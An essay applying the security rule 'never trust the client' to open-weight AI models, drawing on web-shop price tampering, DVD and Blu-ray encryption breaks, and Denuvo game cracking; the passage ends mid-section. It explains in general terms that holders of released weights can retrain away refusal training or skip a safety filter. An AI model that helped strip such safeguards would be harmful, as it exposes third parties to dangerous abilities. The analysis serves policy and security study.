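# Never trusting the client: what software security predicts for safeguards in released model weights

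## The rule, a web form that breaks it, and what a released model hands over

In software security, "never trust the client" means that a restriction running on a machine the user controls binds only the users who leave it alone. Engineers learned this from web shops, films on disc, computer games and game consoles, where companies wanted to keep controlling how people used products already in the public's hands. Developers who release artificial intelligence (AI) models for download are now in a similar position. These models often have safeguards, such as training to refuse to help build a weapon, but the safeguards end up on computers that the developer does not own and cannot see. The history of the older products offers evidence about how long such safeguards are likely to last, and against whom, though models also differ from films and games in important ways.

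### Clients, servers and the line between them

A client is the program or machine in the user's hands, which the user can inspect and change. Web browsers, games and phone apps are all clients. A server is the machine the provider keeps, whose decisions the user cannot alter. The two exchange messages. When somebody buys a lamp online, the browser displays the page, collects the order and sends it to the shop's server, which charges the card and releases the parcel. The buyer can read everything the shop sends to the browser, change it, or replace the browser with a program of their own. The server receives only messages, and an ordinary message doesn't prove what kind of program produced it.

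Security engineers divide such a system with a line they call a trust boundary. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for software designers, uses it to mark off areas with different levels of trust on a diagram of the system's parts and the data that pass between them. In practice, a system's owner can no longer rely on code running as written once it is past the boundary. The script in the shop's web page runs past that boundary, even though the shop may have written it as carefully as the program on its server.

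How well a control holds depends on whether it runs on the provider's computer or the user's. An enforced control holds whether or not the user cooperates, while an advisory one holds only as long as the user leaves it in place. A bank's refusal to pay out more than an account contains is enforced, because the bank's own computer keeps the balance. A warning on the bank's web page that the amount is too large is only advisory if the bank's computer doesn't also check the amount. An honest customer sees the same behaviour either way, which is probably one reason developers mistake advisory controls for enforced ones.

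A well-known wording of the rule comes from online games, where cheating players altered their own copies of the game. In *The Laws of Online World Design*, the designer Raph Koster wrote "Never trust the client" and gave the reason: "The client is in the hands of the enemy." In *How to hack an MMO*, a later essay on massively multiplayer online games, he wrote that people kept attributing the line to him, but he was not the first to say it. The phrasing may have come from Kelton Flinn, another early designer of online games, and Koster was sure that many others had arrived at it independently.

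The word "enemy" is stronger than the argument needs, since most players and shoppers are honest. But a server's owner cannot tell from a message whether its sender is honest, and a safeguard that users can remove does not stop the dishonest few. Koster's further advice, to put nothing on the client, is too strong to take literally, because an empty client could not display anything. He acknowledges in the essay that designers move work onto the client to save bandwidth and make the game faster, and that this creates weak points. A workable version of the rule is that the client may hold anything the owner can safely let users read, alter or delete. It seems fair to test this rule too, since Koster's list opens with a warning, named after the researcher Ola Frosheim Grostad, to take any general law about virtual worlds as a challenge, because one learns more from attacking a law than from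 accepting it.

### A price in a web form

Suppose a shop sells a lamp for £80 and charges £5 for delivery. The page it sends to the browser contains the product number, the price, a box for the quantity and a short script that blocks the order if the price is not £80. A customer who orders two lamps should pay 2 × £80 + £5 = £165. A dishonest customer changes the price on his own copy of the page to £8 and disables the script, so the server receives an order for two lamps at £8 each.

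What happens next depends on the server. If it accepts the price in the message, it charges 2 × £8 + £5 = £21, and the shop sends out £160 worth of lamps for £16. If it ignores that price and uses the product number to look the lamp up in its own database, it finds £80 and charges £165. The customer's edit then changes only the number on his own screen. The same advisory script ran in both cases, but the second shop charged the correct price because it did not depend on the script.

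The server cannot look up the quantity, because only the customer knows how many lamps he wants, but it can check the quantity against limits. Without that check, an order for two lamps and minus one chair at £60 would come to £160 − £60 + £5 = £105.

Much early commercial software worked like the first shop. ISS X-Force's *Form Tampering Vulnerabilities in Several Web-Based Shopping Cart Applications* (2000), an alert from a security company's research team, listed eleven shopping-cart programs that let a buyer set the price. Several tried to verify where an order had come from by reading a label that the browser attaches to its messages, so this check relied on the client too. By the end of a 45-day notice period, one vendor had finished securing its product, seven had modified theirs, and three had supplied no information about a fix. The team advised that shops unable to upgrade should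 check the price of every item in every completed order, but added that a shop charging cards in real time might be unable to do this before the payment went through.

The alert also included a remedy that Lincoln Stein had published in the magazine *Web Techniques* in 1998. The server combines the contents of the form with a secret key to compute a checksum, a short value that changes if any of the contents change. It does this before sending the form and again when the form returns. A customer can still alter the price but cannot supply a matching checksum without the key. The control is enforced even though the client holds the price, because the key never leaves the server and the form must come back before the shop supplies anything.

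### CWE-602 and the uses of an advisory check

The American non-profit MITRE lists this mistake as *CWE-602*, "Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security", in its Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of recurring software flaws. MITRE defines the weakness as a server relying on the client to carry out a mechanism meant to protect the server. In one of its examples, a server accepts one command to log in and another to change a customer's address. The official client sends the second only after the first has succeeded, but the server doesn't check this, so a user with a modified client can change an address without logging in. MITRE classes this as a design flaw, and it can occur even when the client and server each work exactly as their programmers intended.

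The flaw also appears in operational technology, the equipment that runs power, water and similar plants. MITRE cites a 2022 study, OT:ICEFALL, which examined products from ten makers of this equipment and reported 56 vulnerabilities. Several of the makers had relied on the client to check users' identities.

The entry's remedy is to duplicate on the server every security check that the client performs. The client's checks then protect nothing, but MITRE lists three remaining uses for them. If the server receives a value that the client should have blocked, somebody may be attacking it. Honest users who mistype get an immediate and helpful message. The server also spends less time on accidental errors, though MITRE says this saving is typically small. The first use shows that a party that cannot enforce a control may still learn something from it, provided that the party has a server to receive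 the information.

Counts of the flaw differ between databases. In October 2026 GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, a page in a public database of vulnerabilities, listed 285 records under CWE-602. Pages with the same title on two unofficial sites listed fewer that month, with 180 on cve.yack.one and 150 on vuln.today. Part of the gap looks like double counting, because GCVE lists both entries from CVE, the standard catalogue of publicly known flaws, and advisories from the code-hosting company GitHub, many of which repeat the same CVE numbers. The label is also applied loosely. Many of the entries on cve.yack.one are faults in Google's Chrome browser, all published on 30 June 2026, and it is not obvious that a server was relying on a client in any of them. The figures therefore show only that people still often report the mistake under this name. Of the 150 records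 on vuln.today, 55 are rated high or critical and none is marked as known to be exploited.

Individual entries are more telling than the totals because some repeat the mistake made by the shop with the £8 lamp. In November 2025 GCVE published a record of a payment add-on for web shops that applied its controls only in the browser, so people could complete purchases without paying. A January 2026 record describes a prize wheel for websites in which the visitor's browser reported to the server which prize the visitor had won. A March 2026 record describes a loan-management program whose web page blocked negative interest rates but whose server accepted them. The remedy had been public throughout the 26 years since the shopping-cart alert.

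Each of these vendors failed to apply the rule but could have, because it had a server and could move the check there. Somebody who publishes an AI model is in a different position.

### What a developer publishes when it releases weights

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The code that runs it is fairly short. Nearly everything that makes one model differ from another is in its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A large model has many billions of them. To train a model, the developer starts with arbitrary weights, runs the model over an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the predictions, then saves them in a file. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A person who has the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model offline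 and needs nothing further from the developer.

A model fresh from this process will continue almost any text, including text that describes how to do harm. Developers therefore add safety training, usually after the model has learned its abilities, to make it decline harmful requests. A reply that declines is called a refusal. Safety training changes the weights so that words of refusal become the likely continuation of a harmful request. A refusal is therefore an output like any other, not the work of separate code that blocks forbidden subjects. The abilities learned earlier generally remain in the same file.

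Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts so that it drafts in the firm's style. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, and its ease is a large part of why open weights are attractive. But safety training is also a kind of further training, and anyone who holds the weights can train the model again to stop refusing requests. Researchers have measured how much effort this takes.

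Some developers also supply a filter, a smaller second model that reads requests or answers and blocks some of them. A user who downloads both models can run the main one without the filter.

A released model is all client. In the shop example, the web page contained a price but no lamps, so a customer who rewrote the page still had to ask the server for the goods. With a released model, the user already has the goods, because the weights contain any dangerous ability the developer worries about along with the training meant to restrain it. MITRE's remedy of duplicating the check on a server can't be applied because there is no server. Stein's checksum would not help either, because it exposes an altered form when the form is sent back, and a model running on somebody's own machine is never sent back.

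### Hosted and downloaded models

The alternative is to keep the weights and sell or lend their use. A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, and users send it requests through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), written at the University of Oxford when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the leading example of a hosted model, offers a theory of this arrangement. Shevlane observes that a trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can apply. Publishing the file hands over both, while hosting lets people use the tool within limits the provider sets, without giving them the model itself.

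Shevlane divides the controls on a model into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system directly, for what, when and how. Some are built into the software, such as safety training, and others are procedural. A developer that does not want people to use its model for medical diagnosis could try to remove medicine from the training text, or it could vet its users and turn away those who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering the system, or building another version of it, to escape the use controls.

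The second group matters because the first depends on it. Shevlane imagines a developer that builds a system to a high standard of safety and then publishes everything, including the weights and the training code. Users can retrain the model to learn what the developer had deliberately left out, or repeat the training without the penalty for unsafe behaviour. The developer can enforce every use control in the software until the release, but afterwards users can choose whether to keep it. This is true even if the weights, and the refusals in them, are unchanged, because users now control the computer that runs the model.

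| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of users | The provider checks accounts and can close them | Anyone with the file can run it and pass it on |
| Trained refusals | Users can look for wordings that get round them, but cannot retrain the model without the provider's consent | Users can retrain the model |
| Filters | Run on the provider's server | Run if the user starts them |
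| Monitoring | The provider can watch for misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Correction | The provider changes the model for everybody at once | The developer can publish a better version; old copies keep working |
| Withdrawal | The provider can switch off an ability or the whole model | The developer cannot recall the file |

Shevlane prefers hosting, which he calls cloud deployment, for the reasons set out in the table. The provider can put controls on the interface and the rules of access as well as on the model. It can revise those controls as it learns and revoke an ability that proves unsafe, and the user has no local copy to modify. He gives particular weight to revocation because developers are bad at forecasting the effects of their technology and can't take back information they have given away. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 illustrate the kind of control he had in mind. The company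 sorted proposed uses into those it considered generally safe, those it disallowed and those it would judge case by case, and it could enforce these decisions because it could see what customers sent.

Shevlane also considered publishing a model with some part held back, and found this a poor option. Microsoft researchers worried about the offensive output of their chatbot, DialoGPT, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. This could not limit people to harmless uses, because they either got no text from the model, which made the release useless, or found substitute code online and could use all of it. Other ways to protect a model on the user's own hardware existed in 2022, mostly attempts to make fine-tuning fail or to conceal the network's structure. Shevlane thought developers of driverless cars and similar products would need them, since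 a car cannot count on an internet connection, but he still judged the whole effort "an uphill struggle".

The case for hosting has weak points, some of which Shevlane raises himself. Running a service costs money that many academic laboratories do not have, and the provider must defend the weights against theft. Even without stealing the file, a user can collect a hosted model's answers and train another model on them, though usage quotas can hinder this. Moving a control across the trust boundary also makes enforcement possible without guaranteeing it, because the check on the server may be flawed. In August 2026 GCVE published a record of a flaw in JupyterLab, a widely used programming tool, in which the administrator's locks were on the server but had gaps that let ordinary logged-in users bypass them.

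Another objection is that hosting concentrates power in the companies that own the models. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that publishing a model does not distribute power in the way people usually hope. Recipients can use the model as they like but get no say over how others use it, and the people best placed to exploit a new tool are often those who already had authority, data and money. This answer is partly persuasive, but open weights still have most of their advantages. Outside researchers can study a downloaded model without asking permission, and users can adapt it and keep their data on their own machines. Shevlane wants hosted services to recover some of these benefits through supervised fine-tuning and supervised inspection, which concedes that hosting otherwise gives them up. The security argument shows what a developer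 loses by releasing weights, but it does not by itself show that the loss outweighs the gain, and the loss may be small for a model with no dangerous abilities.

### Five questions

Film studios, game publishers and console makers could not always keep their products on a server either, but some still protected them for a useful length of time. No one could have predicted which ones would succeed just from knowing that users controlled the client. Five questions help to tell the cases apart.

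1. What does the protection guard, and from whom? The shop guards its own takings against dishonest buyers, so the party that skimps on security is the party that pays. Safeguards in a released model mostly guard third parties, who had no part in the decision to publish. The opponent matters as much as the asset, since a barrier that stops a casual user may not delay a skilled one.

2. What must the client hold in order to work at all? A browser has to display a price but has no need to set one. A disc player must at some point hold a watchable film. A downloaded model needs its weights, and the open matter is whether they must include the dangerous knowledge.

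3. What stays on a server? For the shop it is the price list, the payment and the warehouse. A product that must keep returning to a server gives its owner repeated chances to check it, to refuse service and to repair a weakness.

4. What does one break give to everyone else? The customer who altered his price has a cheaper pair of lamps, and the next customer must alter an order of his own, at a shop that may have noticed by then. Where the product is a file, one skilled person can remove the protection once and everyone else can copy the result. That is a shared break, and it makes the average user's lack of skill irrelevant.

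5. What value survives the break? A shop that repairs its server after a week has lost a week of mispriced orders and keeps the rest of its business. A publisher that earns most of its money soon after release may be content with a protection that fails in the third month. For a safeguard on a dangerous ability the answer turns on how long that ability would otherwise have been hard to get, and a delay is worth something only if other people use the time to prepare.

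## Encryption on film discs: when the recipient is also the attacker

A film studio that sells a disc has to give the buyer the whole film. From 1997, studios tried to keep some control over it with encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of digits, can read it. Encryption protects bank transfers and military orders very well, but protecting discs was harder because the buyer who had paid to watch the film was also the person the studio wanted to stop from copying it.

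### Alice, Bob and no Carol

Doctorow (2004) explained this problem to Microsoft researchers in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*. He was a novelist who campaigned on copyright for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The talk was about digital rights management (DRM), technology that restricts what buyers can do with a film, song or program.

He starts with an ordinary secret message that Alice sends to Bob and Carol tries to read. Modern cryptographers assume that Carol has intercepted the scrambled text and knows the cipher, the method of scrambling. They publish their ciphers because anyone can invent one that they can't break themselves, and only outside critics will find the flaws. Only the key has to stay secret, and as long as Alice and Bob keep it from Carol, she cannot read the message.

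When Alice sells Bob a film on disc, Bob is both the recipient and the attacker. He has the scrambled film because he bought the disc, and the cipher is well known. He won't pay for a disc he can't unscramble, so Alice also has to supply the key, inside the player. Doctorow concludes that all DRM systems share this weakness, however skilled their designers, and that they are broken in "minutes, sometimes days. Rarely, months."

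Doctorow's argument shows that a buyer's equipment contains everything needed to unlock the film. It doesn't show how long the unlocking takes, which depends on how well the player hides the key. DVD encryption, his own example, lasted about two and a half years after the first discs came out, which is longer than the range he gives.

### From disc to screen

The DVD scheme was the Content Scramble System (CSS), which the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba presented to the studios in 1996. A studio scrambles the film with title keys and scrambles the title keys with a disc key. The disc stores the scrambled film and title keys, along with 409 copies of the disc key, each scrambled with a different player key. Each licensed manufacturer receives a player key and builds it into its machines.

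When the buyer presses play, the player uses its own key to decrypt a copy of the disc key. It then uses the disc key to decrypt the title keys, and the title keys to decrypt the film. These layers allow one disc to work in many makes of player and let the studios leave a compromised player key off future discs. But every working player must contain a player key and, during playback, the decrypted film.

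The studios relied on contracts to keep the player keys secret. Hundreds of manufacturers held licences, according to *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, an August 2000 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in a lawsuit over CSS. The licences barred them from building equipment whose digital output would help people copy films. One careless licensee's product could therefore expose the secret.

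CSS encryption was an enforced control against anyone without a key, at least as long as the cipher remained unbroken. CSS was also meant to let people with a licensed player watch a film but not copy it. That rule was advisory, because it depended on the player working as its manufacturer had built it.

### The defeat of CSS

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only online recovered the keys from a licensed player that ran on Microsoft's operating system. They wrote a program, DeCSS, that saved an unscrambled copy of a film to a computer. The studios' expert witness downloaded DeCSS in seconds and used it to unscramble a store-bought film in 20 to 45 minutes, with virtually no loss of quality. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that hundreds of websites began offering DeCSS near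 the end of 1999.

That November a cryptographer published flaws in the cipher itself, which made it possible to work out all the other player keys. CSS used 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, few enough for a computer to search. American rules at the time forbade manufacturers from exporting anything stronger. A better cipher would have prevented this second failure of CSS, but not the first, which happened because the key was in the buyer's player.

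The studios could not fix this by leaving compromised keys off new discs, because all the keys were compromised and a disc with none of them would not play on any player. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York compared the release of DeCSS to printing the combination of a bank vault in a national newspaper. A bank can change its combination, but a new DVD encryption scheme would have cost far more and might have made existing players useless. By then, more than five million American households owned a DVD player.

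### AACS and the power to revoke

A group of companies that included Disney, Warner Bros., Microsoft and Sony designed the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) as the successor to CSS for high-definition discs. They published the specification in 2005, and the first discs went on sale in April 2006. AACS used a respected public cipher with 128-bit keys, which have far too many possible values for anyone to search. Its designers also expected attackers to break some players, so they gave the owner much more power than CSS had to replace a broken protection (renewal) or cut off compromised devices (revocation) after release.

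Every AACS player contains a set of device keys, and every disc carries a key block, a table that a valid player combines with its device keys to compute the key for the film. The licensing body assigns each player to a leaf of a tree and gives it keys for various groups of leaves. To revoke a player, it issues a new key block that works for groups covering every player except that one. New discs carry the new block, so they do not play on the revoked player, and owners of other players do not have to do anything.

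Attackers looked for keys in software players running on ordinary computers instead of attacking the cipher. By 13 February 2007 somebody had published a key that opened every AACS disc released up to then. In April the licensing body revoked the keys of two popular software players, PowerDVD and WinDVD, and their users had to install updates to watch new films. The first discs with a revised block were due on 22 May, but people opened one on 17 May.

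| Key block version | First discs | Defeat reported | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 301 days |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | 5 days before release |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | None |
| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | About 198 days |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 179 days |

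These dates come largely from posts on hobbyists' forums and don't all mark the same event. For versions 7 and 8, they mark roughly when a commercial copying program could handle the discs, and for version 9, when somebody published a key. The longer intervals at the end therefore don't prove that the later versions were stronger.

Revocation restored an ability that the studios had lost with CSS. They could stop a published key from working on new discs without replacing everybody's player, and attackers then had to find another key. But discs already in people's homes kept their old key blocks, so the old key still opened them, and films that people had already copied needed no key at all. The company that sold the copying program said that revocation would not affect it. Revocation also inconvenienced honest customers, who could not play a newly bought film until they had updated their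 software.

Both schemes are still in this condition. In July 2026, almost 27 years after DeCSS, VideoLAN, the project behind the VLC media player, released a new version of its free software for reading CSS discs. The AACS licensing body has continued to issue key blocks and has passed version 80, though public records of when the later ones were broken are incomplete. Much home viewing has meanwhile moved to streaming, where a server can refuse to send a key to a closed account or an outdated device. But the viewer's device must unscramble the film to show it, so a paying subscriber is still in Bob's position.

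### The Darknet paper

One compromised player would matter little if its owner made a single copy and kept it. In 2002 four Microsoft employees, speaking for themselves and not for the company, analysed what happens when people share. By "darknet" they meant all the networks and technologies that people use to share digital material, from swapped tapes to file-sharing programs. (The word now more often means hidden websites.) Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, start from three assumptions:

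1. Some fraction of users will be able to get any widely distributed item in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy an item if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

The first assumption covers both copies made by experts who defeat the protection and copies that leak before anyone applies it. Whatever the protection, somebody obtains a usable copy and passes it on. The recipients do the same, and on a fast enough network the copy soon reaches everyone who wants it. The strength of the protection affects only the first step. If the network is perfectly efficient, even sophisticated DRM achieves nothing, because one usable copy is enough to supply everyone.

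The paper also describes the opposite case, in which people share only within small, isolated circles. Somebody in each circle has to defeat the protection separately, so even weak DRM works very well. Real networks fall between these extremes. The researchers therefore wanted measurements of how fast material spreads, which they thought could matter more than the details of any DRM design.

They call a system weak if attackers can "break once, break everywhere", meaning that a method that defeats one player also defeats all others of its kind. CSS is their leading example. In a strong system, the knowledge gained from one player is useless against the next. Even a strong system leaks, since the owner of a broken player can unlock and share everything it plays. People can therefore share either a tool like DeCSS, which opens every disc, or an unlocked copy of a single film. Revocation can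 stop the tool from working on new discs, but it has no effect on the copy.

An obvious response is to attack the network. A darknet needs a supply of new items, transmission, storage, playback devices and search. Search was the easiest to attack. The music service Napster left songs on its users' computers but kept a central index of them, and copyright owners used the courts to make it block titles until its users left. Biddle and colleagues expected later systems to do without a central index. If the courts closed those too, they expected friends to keep sharing privately and popular titles to keep spreading, because people's social circles overlap.

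Another proposal was to hide a mark in every film and require all players to check for it and refuse unlicensed copies. The paper gives several reasons this would fail. One is Doctorow's problem again, because most such schemes need a secret key in every detector, and the detectors would be in customers' homes.

The assumptions hold better for some products and periods than for others. Most home users in 2002 still had modems rated at 56,000 bits per second, which would take more than a day to download a compressed film of 650 megabytes. Biddle and colleagues therefore thought that only very determined or price-conscious people would download a film when they could rent one for a few dollars. A student with a connection of 10 million bits per second could in principle download the same film in under ten minutes. The third assumption was false for most film viewers in 2002 and became true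 as broadband spread, although the protection on the discs did not change.

By the same reasoning, the paper concludes that stronger protection may drive customers to the darknet, because a song with DRM is less useful than a pirated copy, while a legally sold song without DRM is just as useful. It advises sellers to compete with the darknet on convenience and low cost. The paper does not rule out making money with DRM, and it cites CSS discs as an enormous commercial success.

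### The cost of a shared break

A simple formula expresses the economics. Let C be the cost of the first break, N the number of people who use it, and c the cost to each of them of finding and making a copy. The average cost per user is then

C/N + c.

Suppose a break takes $50,000 worth of skilled work and 100,000 people use it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York put the price of a blank disc that could hold a compressed film at about $1, so let c be $1. The average cost per person is $50,000/100,000 + $1 = $1.50. If the person who made the break had kept it private, N would be 1 and the cost would be $50,001.

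Suppose the studio makes the first break ten times harder, so that C rises to $500,000 and the average cost rises to $6. If a million people use the break, the average falls back to $1.50. As N grows, C/N shrinks towards zero and the average approaches c, which doesn't depend on the strength of the lock. If people must instead spend an hour that they value at $10 looking for a working copy, c rises to $11, and no increase in N will reduce it.

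The formula gives an average that few people bear. Whoever makes the first break bears all of C, and later users usually bear only c. A large C therefore protects a product fully until somebody is willing to bear it, after which little protection remains. That person doesn't need to expect a profit. The trial judge found that Johansen regarded defeating CSS as an end in itself and a way to demonstrate his talent. Renewal helps the owner because somebody must bear C again for every new version, although experience with earlier versions probably reduces it. The same arithmetic applies to any protection on a file that people can copy, including an altered AI model.

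### Speed bumps

Defenders of DRM often reply that it only needs to stop ordinary customers, as a speed bump slows ordinary drivers. Doctorow objects on technical and social grounds. The technical objection is that an ordinary customer needs only a search engine to benefit from a break that someone else has shared. In the formula, c applies to her rather than C.

Doctorow's social objection is that copy protection stops the wrong people. "Keeping an honest user honest is like keeping a tall user tall," he told the researchers. He described a mother of three who bought *Toy Story* on DVD and tried to copy it to videotape so that her children would not ruin the disc. She connected the machines correctly, but a second protection system spoiled the recording. A gadget costing about $10 would have solved the problem, but she did not know it existed. Professional counterfeiters and competent students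 would not have had this trouble. Doctorow expected people like her to discover file sharing and download the next film instead of buying it.

The technical objection is convincing about what customers can do, but less so about what most of them will do. Searching takes time, downloads may be slow or faulty, and some people do not want to break the law. These are all parts of c, so a legal product can be priced below c. Biddle and colleagues, whom Doctorow cites in support, made the same point when they compared a cheap rental with a long download.

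DVD sales are consistent with the view that DRM helps by adding friction, but they are weak evidence for it. The discs continued to sell after DeCSS appeared, so the break did not destroy the business. But customers may have bought them because they offered a better picture than tape at a reasonable price, and might have bought as many without encryption. The sales do show that a product can survive a publicly shared break when its owner needs most customers to choose the legal version and can tolerate the minority who do not. Friction that deters only most people is not enough for a protection meant to stop everyone.

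### The law against circumvention

The studios also relied on the law. In October 1998 the United States Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, partly to carry out a 1996 international treaty. The act added section 1201 to the copyright statute, which prohibits people from circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works and from offering the public tools designed mainly for that purpose. The section has exceptions, including some for encryption research, security testing and making programs work together.

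The second prohibition matters more against a shared break because it covers the person who supplies the tool to everyone else. It came before the courts when Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, put DeCSS on his website in November 1999 and eight studios sued him. He argued that CSS was too weak to count as a measure that "effectively" controls access. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected this. Under the statute, a measure counts if getting access ordinarily requires a key or process authorised by the copyright owner. If only unbreakable locks counted, the law would not protect the owners who need it. The law thus gives an advisory control legal force, but it does not make the control any harder to remove.

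The judge understood how difficult enforcement would be. He compared traditional book piracy to an illness from a poisoned well, which ends when somebody closes the well, and DeCSS to an infection that passes from person to person. When a preliminary order in January 2000 made Corley remove the program, he kept linking to other sites that offered it, and by July his list had nearly 500 entries. He then argued that a permanent order would be pointless because DeCSS was everywhere. The judge admitted that this possibility troubled him, but he thought that accepting the argument would reward defendants for spreading a program as widely as they could. He banned Corley from posting the program or linking to it, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the order in November 2001.

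The order bound Corley, but people could still get DeCSS. The studios' letters to other websites had only partial success, and a Norwegian court acquitted Johansen of criminal charges. The AACS licensing body had similar trouble in 2007 when it demanded that websites remove a published key. Some popular sites complied at first, then gave in and let their users post it.

The law had more effect on people and companies with something to lose. A manufacturer that wanted to sell DVD players openly in America had to take a licence and accept its terms, because selling them without one was illegal. Doctorow blamed this for a lack of new kinds of player. His only example was a machine that stored 30 films and cost $30,000, though he estimated that its parts were worth about $600. He was arguing a case, but the example does concern a product that its maker could not hide from the studios.

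The law also put researchers at legal risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes two incidents that critics of the law cite. Edward Felten, a university professor, was threatened with legal action if he presented his findings on a system for protecting digital music. Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, faced criminal charges under its ban on circumvention tools. Neither incident led to a definitive ruling on the statute. Both still bear on Doctorow's point that cryptographers find flaws by inviting strangers to attack their work, because a researcher who publishes under their own name is easier to threaten than someone who posts a key anonymously.

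## Copy protection for PC games: paying for delay

Publishers of computer games faced the film studios' problem earlier. The studios wanted encryption that would last as long as people bought discs, but games publishers now pay only to delay copying by a few weeks or months.

### From odd disks to Denuvo

In the 1980s games came on floppy disks, which any home computer could copy. Publishers added irregularities to the disks that ordinary copying did not reproduce, and the game checked for them before it started. Makers of expensive business software often supplied a dongle instead, a small device that plugged into the computer and that the program checked for as it ran. The disks and dongles were hard to copy, but the check was part of a program on the buyer's machine, and anyone who could remove it no longer needed the original disk or the dongle. Later compact-disc checks had the same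 weakness. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, someone with moderate skill could get past a simple one in an afternoon.

More elaborate schemes had uneven results. *Spore* used a protection called SecuROM, but a group called Reloaded put out a working copy in 2008, four days before the game went on sale. *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory*, which used a rival scheme called StarForce, went uncracked for 424 days.

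Denuvo is an Austrian company formed in 2014, when managers bought out the firm that had developed SecuROM. Its main product, Anti-Tamper, first appeared that September in the football game *FIFA 15*. Anti-Tamper is meant to stop people from removing the DRM that online stores such as Steam use to tie a game to the buyer's account. It builds its checks into the game's code, so a cracker (someone who removes copy protection) cannot defeat it by removing a single check. It also runs parts of the code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, which makes them much harder to follow. The game takes a fingerprint of the player's hardware and contacts Denuvo's servers from time to time.

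All this is obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it works as before but is hard to understand or alter. A cracker with enough patience can still separate the checks from the game, and Denuvo has been fairly open about this. Its sales director, Elmar Fischer, has said that initial sales are what matters and that the protection only needs to work for a few weeks (Kaczmarek, 2019).

Copy protection also causes problems for honest customers. They can activate a game only a limited number of times, and they may lose it if the activation servers close. Many also complain that Denuvo slows games down, which the company denies.

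### How long protected games lasted

The history in Tom's Hardware gives rough figures for successive versions.

| Period | How long the protection held |
|---|---|
| Launch in 2014 | About a month |
| The next major version, until 2017 | About a year and a half |
| 2017 | Cracks on the day of release became normal |
| 2018 to 2019 | Weeks or months per game, until crackers caught up again |
| 2020 to 2025 | Most games stayed uncracked, and the rest fell long after release |
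| Early 2026 | Some games fell on the day of release |

The long quiet period may have had as much to do with the crackers as with the software. Only two people, known as Empress and voices38, seem to have been working on Denuvo in those years. The work needed rare skills and a lot of free time, and it was mostly unpaid. A protection can last for years because few capable people are interested in attacking it, and its owner may wrongly conclude that it is strong.

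Until December 2025, crackers removed the protection from one game at a time. That month, a group called MKDev published a new method, a bypass that leaves the protection in the game but makes it accept a pirated copy. Other people soon adapted the bypass to many games. Denuvo had become more like what the Darknet paper calls a weak system, where a single method defeats every product of the same kind. Tom's Hardware reports that a bypass for *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared an hour after the game's release, although Ganesan (2026), in *Resident Evil Requiem Denuvo Protection Fully Cracked Weeks After Release*, reports that it took days.

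At first, players who used the bypass had to switch off most of Windows's low-level security and give a stranger's program complete control of the computer. Some preferred to wait for a proper crack, and voices38 released one for *Resident Evil Requiem* about six weeks after launch. Ganesan reports that voices38 had been building tools for recent versions of Denuvo and claimed that a crack took only about two weeks with them, when earlier ones had usually taken months. In terms of the formula from the film discs, the bypass took little initial work per game but was a heavy burden on each user. The crack took more initial work but was easier on users, and the tools then reduced that work for the next crack.

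The protection on the remaining games was soon defeated. *Легендарную защиту Denuvo окончательно сломали* (24tv, 2026) reports that 52 Denuvo games were still uncracked at the end of March, most of them sports and racing games that need a constant connection to the developer's servers. By 27 April none was left, according to *Хакери вперше "зламали" всі ігри з сумнозвісним Denuvo, але є нюанс* (УНІАН, 2026), though many had only been bypassed. Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* allows for a few virtual-reality exceptions. The games that relied most on a server were among the last to be defeated. A pirated copy presumably still lacks the online matches, which need the publisher's server.

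Irdeto, which has owned Denuvo since 2018, promised stronger versions that would not reach deeper into players' computers. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reports that voices38 released five cracks on one day in early September 2026. On 14 September Denuvo sued under the American ban on circumvention, listing 26 games, without knowing who voices38 was. By late November the court had let Denuvo demand records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, the owner of Steam, but IT之家's *Denuvo 追查破解者 voices38 身份未果* (2026) reports that it still had no name and was asking for an extension to March 2027.

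The lawsuit may still have had some effect. VGC's *Denuvo asks to subpoena Discord, Valve and Reddit to identify hacker* reports that DenuvOwO, a separate group that had released bypasses for dozens of games, disbanded and cited the case as one of its concerns. Voices38 promised to carry on but then released nothing for more than a month, according to GSMinfo's *Куди зник voices38, найвідоміший зламувач Denuvo* (October 2026), and nobody has confirmed why.

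### What the delay is worth

William Volckmann, an economist and mathematician at the University of North Carolina, tried to estimate the sales Denuvo saves. His study, *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, covers 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise's *Games*.

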